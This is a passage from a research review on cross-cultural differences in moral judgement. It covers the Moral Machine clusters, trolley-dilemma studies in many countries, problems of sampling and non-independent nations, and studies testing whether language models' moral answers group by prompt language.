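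The repeat makes it unlikely that the wording of the descriptions created the three clusters. It doesn't separate language from culture more generally, because people who skipped the text in France still mostly spoke French and had grown up with French schools and newspapers. Most studies of language models have no equivalent check, because they give the model the dilemma as text. If a model's answers differ between French and Japanese, the translation could be the cause.

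Users who opened the text description had stronger preferences on average, perhaps because the small pictures did not always make clear who was a doctor or an executive.

### What the preferences go with

Awad and colleagues also compared the countries' scores with economic and cultural statistics, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means two measures rank countries identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

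| Moral Machine measure | Country statistic | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | Individualism | 0.50 | 87 |
| Sparing the young | Individualism | 0.43 | 87 |
| Sparing lawful pedestrians | Rule of law | 0.30 | 122 |
| Sparing lawful pedestrians | GDP per person (log) | 0.34 | 110 |
| Sparing higher status | Economic inequality | 0.41 | 98 |
| Sparing women | Women's health and survival relative to men's | 0.29 | 104 |
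| Distance from the United States | Cultural distance from the United States | 0.49 | 72 |

Awad and colleagues suggest plausible but untested explanations, and say they are not trying to establish causes. They link the weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries to respect for older members of the community. For the correlation between economic inequality and the preference for executives, they suggest that people who often encounter inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both. In the supplement, they add that richer people may be overrepresented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries, and may favour characters like themselves. In that case, the correlation would be partly due to who visited the site.

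The last row of the table is the most relevant to clustering because it uses all nine scores. Countries that are closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also tend to have moral profiles more similar to that of the United States.

In a regression on 65 countries, cultural distance still predicted moral distance after Awad and colleagues controlled for physical distance from the United States, so geography alone does not account for the relationship. But the two predictors together explained only 18% of the variation, so much of the difference between a country's profile and the American one must come from other sources, including sampling error.

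The correlation also uses only distances from the United States. Two countries can be equally far from the United States morally but very far from each other, for instance if one has a much stronger preference for sparing the young than the United States does and the other a much weaker one. Testing whether the whole pattern of moral similarity follows culture would require the distances between all pairs of countries.

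Awad and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.58, between moral distance and genetic distance from the United States. They measured genetic distance using genes that have no effect on behaviour, and interpreted it as an indicator of shared ancestry. Populations that separated recently have had less time to diverge culturally and may borrow norms from each other more easily. But when they controlled for physical distance, the regression explained only 6% of the variation.

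### Who took part

The most common objection to the Moral Machine is that its participants were self-selected and mostly young and male. Women made up 27% of those who gave their details. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and make three replies.

They first argue that the visitors resemble the people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them early. This may be a good reply for a carmaker, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how moral judgements differ between whole populations. The pedestrians whom a car might hit are also not all technology enthusiasts.

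For their second reply, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American data. They divided users into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and gave each group the weight it has in a large census survey. Twenty groups had no Moral Machine users, but these made up less than 4% of the census sample. Reweighting left the direction and order of the preferences unchanged, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. They say this method assumes that, within each group, people who visited the site are like those who did not. They also note that the other 129 countries would need the same analysis.

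Correcting for sex or age might not change most countries' scores very much. In a regression on 492,921 users, none of the six personal characteristics changed the probability of a choice by as much as 0.1. If men and women differ by less than 10 percentage points, raising the share of women from 27% to 50% would change a country's share of choices by less than 2.3 points. Countries differ by up to about 10 points on sparing the young, but only by 4 or 5 on staying on course, so a shift of close to 2.3 points could still matter for some scores.

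Selection bias affects the clustering mainly when it differs between countries. If visitors were young, male and well educated to the same degree everywhere, the national averages would be off by similar amounts and the distances between countries would change little. But visitors are probably less representative of the population in countries where few people have internet access, or where the site was not available in the local language, than in the United States, and reweighting the American sample cannot detect this difference.

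The third reply is that the results agree with known cultural groups and economic statistics, which would be surprising if the data were mostly noise. This is a fair defence of the data as a whole, but it gives little reason to trust the results for any one country. Also, if the clusters' resemblance to the Inglehart–Welzel map is the evidence that the sample is reliable, it cannot also count as an independent finding that moral judgements follow the map.

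### Small national samples

Awad and colleagues set the minimum of 100 respondents by rule of thumb, without calculating the sample size they needed. Scores from the smallest samples have wide margins of error, but Ward's method gives them the same weight as scores from the largest.

Some of the odd placements in the tree may therefore be due to sampling noise. Noise in the small samples can also affect the placement of countries with larger samples, because each country's standardised scores depend on all the countries. The data are public, so other researchers could check this by raising the minimum sample to, say, 1,000 respondents per country, or by running a bootstrap test.

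### Forced choices and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to answer that a car should ignore sex or status. Bigman and Gray argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the experiment therefore found preferences for unequal treatment that most people do not hold.

In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose between, for example, killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, and 87.7% chose to save women. Others could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

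In *Reply to*, a response in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording. They argue that the third option is more attractive because, unlike the first two, it does not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They add that Moral Machine visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If most had done so, the score for age would have been close to zero.

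Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated the point about wording in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues note that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

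Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from nine sliders, which users could adjust after a session to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, all of which had low scores in the main experiment. The most common position was away from the midpoint for humans over pets, more lives, the young and the lawful. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly conflicted only on status, where users favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

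Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the users who had moved the relevant slider, and found the same pattern. The two sides still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while most slider users seem to have wanted some preference for the young.

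Neither side tested how an option of equal treatment would change the clusters. Bigman and Gray's participants came from two countries, both in the Western cluster. But the Southern cluster stands out partly for its stronger preferences for women, fit people and people of high status, the three attributes on which Bigman and Gray's second study found the strongest support for equal treatment. If people in Latin America and France also chose equal treatment when they could, the scores on all three would shrink towards zero, and the Southern cluster would lose much of what distinguishes it. A difference might remain in how people choose when they have to, but that is a narrower finding than a difference in what they think cars should do.

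## Region, language and individual differences in other human data

The Moral Machine's three clusters come from one website and one kind of dilemma. If they reflect general moral differences between parts of the world, other surveys and experiments should produce similar groups. Some do separate East Asia from English-speaking countries, but many other groupings change depending on the survey or experiment used, and most moral disagreement is between people in the same country.

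### The zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map

The 2017 version of the Inglehart–Welzel map has nine zones: English-speaking, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox, Baltic, Latin America, African-Islamic, South Asian and Confucian. Inglehart and Welzel plot each country by its two scores, then draw boundaries around countries with a common religious, linguistic or regional heritage, rather than using a clustering algorithm. Some zones are named after a church (Orthodox), others after a language (English-speaking) or a place (South Asian). Earlier versions had separate African and Islamic zones and no Baltic one.

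When a set of moral clusters matches these zones, it is therefore partly matching the religions, languages and regions that guided how the zones were drawn. This is true of the Moral Machine's nine smaller clusters, which Awad and colleagues validated against the map.

The countries' positions on the map are better evidence than the boundaries between groups. Confucian societies are among the most secular, while South Asian ones are more traditional. The Moral Machine puts Japan and China in the same Eastern cluster as India and Pakistan, so it does not reproduce this division.

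Some later analyses, including one by Inglehart, found that a single dimension can summarise the values on the map. This dimension roughly follows economic development, from poor, traditional societies to rich, self-expressive ones. If that is right, the zones may be sections of a gradient rather than separate groups.

### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

In June 2017, the Moral Machine website added a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. Switch is the standard version, in which the trolley can be diverted onto a side track. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. In Footbridge, a man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the trolley.

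Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors, with at least 200 from each country. On average, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three scenarios ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied.

Awad and colleagues tested for sampling error by checking whether differences between countries shrank as samples grew. The gap between Switch and Loop was nearly the same in all countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge still varied widely among them, which suggests that countries really differ in how much people object to pushing someone.

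The clearest regional pattern is in Asia, where the six societies least willing to sacrifice all have a Confucian heritage. The Asian societies in the study, from most to least willing, are Vietnam, Israel, Turkey, India, Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. The pattern in Europe is less clear. Hungary and Portugal fall between Britain and Ireland, and Czechia ranks first while neighbouring Austria ranks second to last.

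Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan and drew conclusions about West and East. Awad and colleagues point out that these comparisons probably exaggerate the difference, because Americans are among the most willing Westerners, and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing Asians. Vietnam is at the most willing end of the Asian list, and it is also in the Moral Machine's Western cluster. But both results come from visitors to the same website, so they could reflect the kind of Vietnamese person who visits it. The researchers estimate that a third of the participants in the trolley study were young, college-educated men.

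Awad and colleagues propose an explanation based on relational mobility, the ease with which people can form new relationships, rather than on region. Other research, all of it in Western countries, has found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others. Seeming less trustworthy could do people more harm where they cannot easily replace the friends they lose. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The relation remained after controls for individualism, national income and religiosity. The correlations were higher within Asia, at 0.83 to 0.95, but judging by the reported p-values, they are based on only six countries.

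### Testing the three clusters with new participants

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to test whether two features of a dilemma matter everywhere. The first is personal force, such as pushing someone with one's own hands. The second is intention, which here means that the victim's death is needed to save the others. The researchers divided the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, the same labels as in the Moral Machine, but did not test whether the new data would produce these clusters.

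Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), in a trolley dilemma and in a similar one about a speedboat.

| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in rating due to personal force, trolley | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Drop in rating due to personal force, speedboat | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Extra drop from personal force when the death is also intended, trolley | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
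| Participants in the test of the extra drop | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |

Personal force lowered the ratings in every cluster. The drop was largest in the Southern cluster for the trolley story and in the Eastern cluster for the speedboat story.

The Eastern sample was too small to establish the difference between East and West that the third row seems to show. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per cluster, but their main analysis excluded 80.6% of all participants, mostly for already knowing the trolley problem or failing attention checks. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence of the extra drop in the Eastern cluster too, though only for the trolley problem.

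The exclusions also affected the clusters unequally. About 19% of Eastern participants reported that the dilemmas confused them, compared with 9% of Western participants. Western participants were more likely to already know the trolley problem. The people left in each cluster may therefore differ in more than culture. Bago and colleagues expected people in collectivist countries to be more sensitive to the combination of force and intention, but their planned tests were inconclusive.

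### What a refusal to sacrifice means

Whether a study finds a cultural difference can depend on the questions it uses. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 94 English and 94 Chinese participants four dilemmas in which they could flip a switch or push someone to save five others from death or severe injury. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable, then how likely they were to do it themselves.

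The two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept, but the Chinese participants were less likely to say that they would act. A cluster analysis of the first question might therefore put England and China together, while an analysis of the second might separate them. The Chinese participants' greater reluctance appeared in the switch dilemmas and hardly at all in the pushing ones. (One sentence in the results reverses the direction, but the abstract and the discussion agree on this one.)

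Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants care more about the people who would disapprove. The evidence is modest. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, and the follow-up tests treated each person's four answers as if they came from four people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The Chinese sample was also younger (27 on average, compared with 40) and included more women.

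Even a clear difference in willingness to sacrifice would have several possible meanings. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, note that someone who refuses to divert the trolley may care less about the number of deaths, care more about the rule against killing, or simply prefer not to act. Their model estimates these tendencies separately. C is the probability that consequences decide the answer, N the probability that a moral norm decides it if consequences do not, and I the probability of choosing inaction if neither does. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the probability of acting is

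P(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose C is 0.3 and N is 0.2 in two countries, but I is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. About 64% of people in the first country would make the sacrifice, compared with 52% in the second. A researcher who saw only these percentages might conclude that people in the second country care less about saving lives, although the countries differ only in I, the preference for inaction.

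To estimate all three numbers, researchers also need dilemmas in which a norm requires action, and others in which acting would do more harm than good. The cross-national trolley studies had neither. In earlier research that Jiang and Harvey describe, Chinese participants who would not flip the switch most often explained that they had no right to intervene, which is some reason to suspect that inaction matters.

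### Two small communities

Online studies miss people without internet access, and therefore most small-scale societies. For *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) interviewed adults in a village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. Most families there grow their own food, and the villagers build and repair shared buildings together.

In the first of two studies, about 94% of participants said they would pull the lever to save five people, and 78% said they would push the large man. In a local version with stampeding cattle, 94% said they would close a gate to redirect the herd, and 62% said they would push a man into its path. These figures are higher than those for all 42 countries in the online study, except that the 62% is slightly lower than the share of Vietnamese visitors who said they would push the man off the footbridge.

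Many villagers explained their answers in terms of the community. One said that burying five people would be a lot of work, and another that the Mayangna are few, so five deaths would be a great loss. The percentages are uncertain because only about 30 people answered each question and because refusals rose from 8.5% to 27.7% among the 47 people who took part in two rounds. In every scenario of the second study, however, at least 60% again rated the sacrifice good or very good.

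According to Winking and Koster, earlier researchers found that the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, chose to sacrifice one person less often than any other population studied, and attributed this to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge. A Yali man who refuses may have a consequentialist reason, to prevent further deaths, whereas a European who refuses may be following a rule against killing. If so, the same answer measures different things in the two populations, which is a problem of measurement equivalence.

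These two small communities differ greatly in their moral judgements, so living in a small community does not by itself produce a single moral profile. National averages also hide such communities, because even if everyone in the village took part, Nicaragua's average would not change much.

### Moral foundations and everyday dilemmas

Moral foundations theory holds that people everywhere share basic moral concerns, such as care and authority, but that cultures weigh them differently. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire could therefore be a good source of national profiles, provided its scores mean the same thing in every country.

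The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-factor structure of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not appear in a study of 27 countries, and that a comparison of Iran with the United States did not support measurement equivalence. The revised version (MFQ-2) performed better when tested in 19 countries. But *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a study of trainee teachers in Ghana, found several unreliable scales, including purity.

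These studies test whether the questionnaire works and do not establish that countries form regional groups. Nineteen countries would also be few for identifying such groups, because a region with only two or three countries could look distinctive if one country's respondents were unusual.

Everyday situations might be a better test of moral judgement than trolley problems. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) asked 25 hospital staff in Tehran to rate 150 short scenarios on topics such as lying, lending money and infidelity. They rated each one on 13 scales, including harm, illegality and moral appropriateness. A factor analysis of ten scales found the same three factors as an earlier American study: norm violation, intention and social affect. The main exception was the scale for how social a situation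 was, which was less strongly related to social affect in Iran.

This comparison does not fully support the paper's title, because factor analysis examines which ratings rise and fall together, not how high they are. If Iranians rated every scenario two points less appropriate than Americans did, the factors could still be identical. The study suggests that 25 educated people in Tehran connect harm, law and wrongness much as Americans do, but it does not establish whether the two groups approve of the same acts.

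### How much of the variation lies between countries

A standard way to compare variation between and within groups is the fixation index, which comes from genetics:

F_ST = variance between groups / total variance

*Why cultural distance can promote* explains that an index value near 0 means each group is about as varied as the whole population, and a value near 1 means people within each group are nearly alike. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) applied the index to the World Values Survey, using survey answers in place of genes. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* notes that they used the 2005 and 2010 waves.

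*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* summarises their comparisons of the United States or China with other countries, in which the index ranged from 0.10 to 0.20. This means that 80% to 90% of the variation in answers lies within countries. Groups inside a single country differed by up to 0.12, so some of them are further apart than some pairs of countries. These values are still large compared with genetic differences between populations, which are usually about a tenth as large.

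An invented example shows what such a value implies for individuals. Suppose 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B find divorce acceptable. The overall share is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country is 0.2 from the overall share, so the variance between them is 0.2² = 0.04. The index is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, well within the range that Muthukrishna and colleagues found.

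If 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B accept divorce, and one person is picked at random from each, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that only the person from A accepts it. The two agree in 42% of pairs, and only the person from B accepts divorce in the remaining 9%. So even with a gap of 40 percentage points between the countries, the person from A is not the more permissive one in 51% of pairs.

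Individual choices in the Moral Machine depend even less on country. In each country, about 70% to 80% of choices favour the young. Even if the share were 70% in half the countries and 80% in the other half, country would account for only 1.3% of the variation in single choices. Much of the rest comes from other features of the dilemmas. In Jiang and Harvey's experiment, culture accounted for 1% of the variation in answers, while whether the dilemma involved a switch or a push accounted for about 7%.

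Countries can nevertheless form clear and stable clusters, because averaging over thousands of people removes most individual variation. The two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map capture more than 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators, but only 39% of the variation between individuals in the reconstruction described earlier.

Combining many questions has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of people in country A and 30% of people in country B would answer yes to each of 25 unrelated questions. Someone who saw all 25 of a person's answers could guess that person's country correctly about 98% of the time, by choosing the country whose majority the person agreed with more often. But someone who knew only the country would still guess about 30% of the person's answers wrong. Real answers are related to one another, so 98% is too high, but it is still easier to guess a person's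 country from many answers than to guess each answer from the country.

We learn even less about an individual from their cluster than from their country, because countries in the same cluster differ. If a prediction already accounts for someone being Mexican, adding that she is from the Southern cluster cannot improve it.

### Region, language, religion, wealth and ancestry

When neighbouring countries have similar moral profiles, region may be only a proxy for something else, since neighbours often have related languages, the same religion, similar incomes and a common history.

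Wealth clearly matters to a country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map but does not determine it. Across countries, secular-rational values correlate at 0.65 with the share of industry in the economy, and self-expression values correlate at 0.73 with the share of services. The United States, however, is much more traditional than other rich countries, with levels of religiosity and national pride like those of some developing societies. Religion is harder to isolate because the zones were defined partly by it. The controls in the trolley study don't isolate it either, since a devout Catholic country and a devout Muslim one can have the same religiosity score.

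The effects of language and region are easier to separate, because colonisation spread European languages to other continents. The Moral Machine groups Spain with Portugal rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America, which is evidence against grouping by language. In the trolley data, English-speaking countries rank high within their continents. The United States is first in the Americas and Britain is second in Europe, although the ranks of Australia and New Zealand are uninformative because they are the only two countries from Oceania. The pattern could reflect language, shared ancestry or institutions, and Canada is an exception because it ranks below Mexico.

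Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, tried to separate geography from shared cultural ancestry. They measured geographic closeness by the distance between capitals. For ancestry, they used a family tree of the world's languages, on the assumption that nations with related languages often inherited other parts of their culture from the same source. The linguistic closeness of nations l and m is

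w_lm = Σ_j Σ_k p_lj × p_mk × s_jk

where p_lj is the share of people in l who speak language j, p_mk is the share in m who speak language k, and s_jk is the closeness of the two languages on the tree. Switzerland's closeness to France thus depends on its German and Italian speakers as well as its French speakers.

Shared ancestry explained roughly half of the variation between nations in traditional versus secular values, and about 80% in survival versus self-expression values. Geography also mattered for traditional versus secular values, but the evidence for survival versus self-expression values was unclear. Ancestry therefore seems at least as important as geography for these values. The language tree also reflects migration, conquest and the spread of religions, so this does not mean that speaking a language changes people's values.

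### Why neighbouring nations are not independent cases

Common origins also make it hard to explain moral differences using correlations across countries. Suppose a dozen former Spanish colonies all have high inequality and a strong preference for sparing the young. A standard test would count them as twelve independent pieces of evidence that the two go together, even though the colonies may have inherited both from the same colonial history and so be closer to one.

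To measure how badly this can mislead researchers, Claessens and colleagues simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection, but nearby or culturally related nations had similar values. A standard test should find a false relation about 5% of the time. It did so in up to 77% of cases when nearby nations were strongly similar, and in up to 36% when culturally related nations were.

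The usual controls did not work well. Controlling for continent left a false positive rate of 35% when geographic similarity was strong, and controlling for language family left a rate of 32% when similarity due to ancestry was strong. Grouping by continent treats Portugal and Finland as equally European, although each has much closer neighbours. Researchers also disagree about which regions to use, as noted in *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems*. Models that used the full table of linguistic distances removed the false positives due to ancestry, while those that used geographic distances reduced the rate due to geography to 23%.

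Claessens and colleagues reviewed 50 highly cited studies of cultural values and found that only 8% tried to control for these connections. They then reanalysed twelve published correlations about values or economic development, and six were compatible with no relation once they added their controls.

The same doubt applies to the explanations of moral differences discussed so far. The Moral Machine analysis found a correlation of 0.30 between the rule of law and sparing lawful pedestrians, but it treated 122 countries as independent data points. The correlation between relational mobility and sacrifice also assumes independence, although it depends heavily on a few Asian societies with historical ties. Controlling for income and individualism does not solve the problem if neighbours also resemble each other for other reasons.

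Similarity between neighbours is part of what researchers look for when they cluster countries. It becomes a problem when they explain the clusters or use shuffled countries as a baseline, as in the Mantel test.

*Parasites and politics* describes a partial solution, comparing pairs of closely related cultures. If relational mobility affects moral judgement, the more mobile culture in each pair should usually be more willing to sacrifice. Each pair provides a separate test, but there are far fewer pairs than countries.

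### Judging in a foreign language

Comparing countries cannot fully separate the effect of using a language from the effect of growing up among its speakers. Studies of bilinguals can separate them better, because researchers can give people with the same background a dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one.

Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who read the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language were more willing to push the man off the bridge. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the same effect in the footbridge dilemma but none in the switch dilemma. A meta-analysis that Gawronski and Ng discuss also found the effect only in dilemmas that involve personal harm, where it was very small.

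Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language changes moral judgements because people have less access to social and moral norms in it, since they learned most of those norms in their native language. In further scenarios, language affected judgements when an action broke a norm, which fits this account. Another possible explanation is that a foreign language weakens emotions. Geipel and colleagues did find weaker emotions, but in both dilemmas, and the change in emotion did not account for the change in judgement. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the effect to regional languages, so it may not depend on the language being foreign.

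Reading in a foreign language could distort comparisons between countries, but it is unlikely to explain much of the ranking. The Moral Machine website had no Vietnamese, Czech or Hungarian version, so many visitors from those countries read the trolley dilemmas in a second language, and all three countries rank high for their continents. But the site also had no Danish or Greek version, and Denmark and Greece rank low in Europe. The foreign-language effect is also small.

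The experiments with bilinguals are the closest human parallel to changing the language of a model's prompt, but they give no reason to expect a shift towards the opinions of a particular country. According to Geipel and colleagues, an Italian who reads a dilemma in English becomes more willing to push the man because Italian norms come to mind less easily, not because English ones take their place.

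## Whether model answers group by the language of the prompt

Bilingual people don't take on another nation's moral views when they read a dilemma in its language, but a language model's answers might reflect those views, because the model learned each language from texts that its speakers wrote. If so, its answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean should resemble one another more than they resemble its answers in French. Researchers have found large differences between prompt languages, but the languages have not formed the same groups as human populations do.

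### Ten languages in the Moral Machine

Two studies tested most directly whether model answers group by the language of the prompt. They used models from 2024 and earlier, which are now out of date, but the published data still help explain where language clusters come from.

Vida and colleagues computed each model's nine Moral Machine scores (AMCEs) in ten languages, then clustered the languages with Ward's method. They also used a rule to assign each language to one of the human clusters: English, French, German, Portuguese and Russian to the Western; Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean to the Eastern; and Spanish alone to the Southern. None of the seven models with usable answers grouped the languages this way.

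| Model | Error | Strength of preferences | Position of languages in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.672 | 0.26 | Spanish near Portuguese and English, Arabic far from the rest |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.394 | 0.10 | No resemblance to the human clusters |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.367 | 0.06 | No resemblance |
| MPT 7B | 0.336 | 0.0 | No resemblance, some languages missing |
| Falcon 7B | 0.328 | 0.0 | No resemblance, some languages missing |
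| MPT 30B | 0.319 | 0.0 | English and Spanish near the Eastern languages |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.299 | 0.15 | Spanish and Russian near the Eastern languages |

The error is the root mean squared difference between the model's AMCEs and the human ones. Strength is the average absolute value of the AMCEs, which is 0.27 for people.

MPT 30B had no significant preferences, so its tree mostly reflects noise. Yet Vida and colleagues name MPT 30B, Gemini and Llama 3 70B as the three models whose trees come closest to the human clusters. If noise can produce a tree that resembles the human clusters about as well as those of Gemini and Llama 3 70B, the partial resemblance of those two is weak evidence of a cultural pattern.

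Vida and colleagues judged the trees by eye and reported no agreement score. They say a direct comparison is impossible because the human clusters consist of countries rather than languages. With only one language, a Southern cluster could appear only as a single branch. They suggest that Spanish appeared near Western languages because much of the Spanish training text came from Spain, but they did not examine the training data.

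Every model with clear preferences had its smallest error in the Eastern languages. Gemini's error, for example, was 0.263 there and 0.318 in the Western ones. This does not mean that the models think more like people in East Asia, because human preferences are weakest in the Eastern cluster and a model with weak preferences is automatically closer to it. Even Falcon 7B, which had no significant preferences, had an error of 0.314 for the Eastern languages and 0.335 for the Western ones.

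The share of invalid sessions was 38% in Arabic, 28% in Russian, 16% in Spanish, 15% in French, 7% in Chinese, 5% in Japanese, 4% in German and 1% in English. Most of the invalid sessions came from Falcon 7B and MPT 7B. Gemini's rate was at most 3% in any language and GPT-3.5's at most 2%, so missing answers cannot explain why their trees differ from the human one.

The average rates of invalid sessions for Spanish and Portuguese are probably too high. They include a rate of 100% for Llama 3 8B in Spanish and for Llama 3 70B in Portuguese, but the averages for those two models include 0% for the same sessions. Vida and colleagues also describe where Portuguese falls in Llama 3 70B's tree, which they could not do without valid answers. If the two 100% entries are errors, the average falls from 16% to about 2% for Spanish and from 30% to about 15% for Portuguese.

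### 107 languages and four clusters

Jin and colleagues extended the test to 107 languages and 19 models. For their data set, MultiTP, they wrote 460 self-driving-car dilemmas in English and translated them with Google Translate. Each model had to complete a sentence about whom the car should save, with the two options in both orders. Its profile in a language consists of six percentages: how often it spared humans, women, the fit, people of higher status, the young and the larger group. They then grouped the languages with k-means, using the elbow rule to settle on four clusters. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human preferences, were as follows:

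| Cluster | Entries | Some of the languages | Distinctive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | Amharic, Dutch, Georgian, Hausa, Maltese, Tamil, Yoruba | Sometimes spares pets over humans |
| B | 32 | German, Italian, Persian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Turkish | None reported |
| C | 33 | Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese | None reported |
| D | 17 | Hungarian, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Thai, Uyghur, Zulu | Nearly indifferent between fit and unfit people |

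These clusters don't follow region or language family. English is in the same cluster as Finnish and Chinese, while Spanish is in a different cluster from Portuguese, Catalan and Galician. Serbian is also in a different cluster from Croatian and Bosnian, although speakers of the three understand one another easily.

Jin and colleagues plotted average preferences for the human Western, Eastern and Southern clusters but reported no statistical test of whether languages from the same region had similar profiles. Their published lists allow a rough check. With the ten Moral Machine languages assigned to regions as Vida and colleagues did, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the human and model clusters is 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B (whose list omits Japanese), 0.08 for GPT-4 and −0.13 for GPT-3. All three values are close to zero, the value expected by chance, though ten languages are too few to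 rule out a modest relation.

The clusters also differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 have 101 entries in common, but the ARI between their clusters is only 0.01. GPT-4 groups English with Finnish but not with Chinese, while GPT-3 separates English from both. If the clusters came from cultural patterns found in all large collections of text, two models trained on such collections should produce more similar clusters.

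Hebrew accidentally appears twice in the list of languages because Google Translate has two codes for it. This provides a further check, since the two entries should have nearly identical profiles. They fall in the same cluster for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4, but in different clusters for GPT-3. GPT-3 was also the most affected by the order of the options, giving the same answer in both orders 87% of the time, compared with 94% or more for all the other models.

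Jin and colleagues measured the spread across languages as a standard deviation, which ranges from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. It is unclear from their formula whether this is an average per preference or combines all six. If it combines all six, it corresponds to about 6 to 10 points for a typical preference. Human choices vary less than that between countries on most of these factors. On age, for example, the countries with the weakest and strongest preferences are about 10 points apart. Models of this period therefore varied more by language than people vary by country, but in a different pattern.

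Some of that variation comes from wording. Jin and colleagues rewrote the opening sentence of the dilemmas in five ways and tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Agreement among the versions, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.56. In about a quarter of cases, fewer than four of the five versions produced the same answer. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the clustering for each version, so it is unknown how many languages would change clusters.

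### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

Newer work on moral judgement covers fewer languages but separates their effects more carefully. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked 13 models whether the narrator had acted wrongly in each of 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese data set. Verdicts were 1.1 to 10.6 percentage points more lenient when both the story and the model's written reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English.

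For nine of the models, Li and colleagues also paired stories in English with reasoning in Chinese, and the reverse. On the Reddit stories, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of guilty verdicts by 7.2 points, while changing the language of the story moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese stories, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Most studies change both languages at once, so they cannot show this difference.

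Changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and considerably more for some models. It moved the average less because more of its reversals cancelled out. The story's language therefore seems to push verdicts in both directions, while the reasoning language makes them systematically harsher or milder.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, influenced the verdicts. The order of importance hardly changed between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The verdicts differed mainly in severity. Two languages that differ only in severity would be close by a correlation-based distance but not by a Euclidean one.

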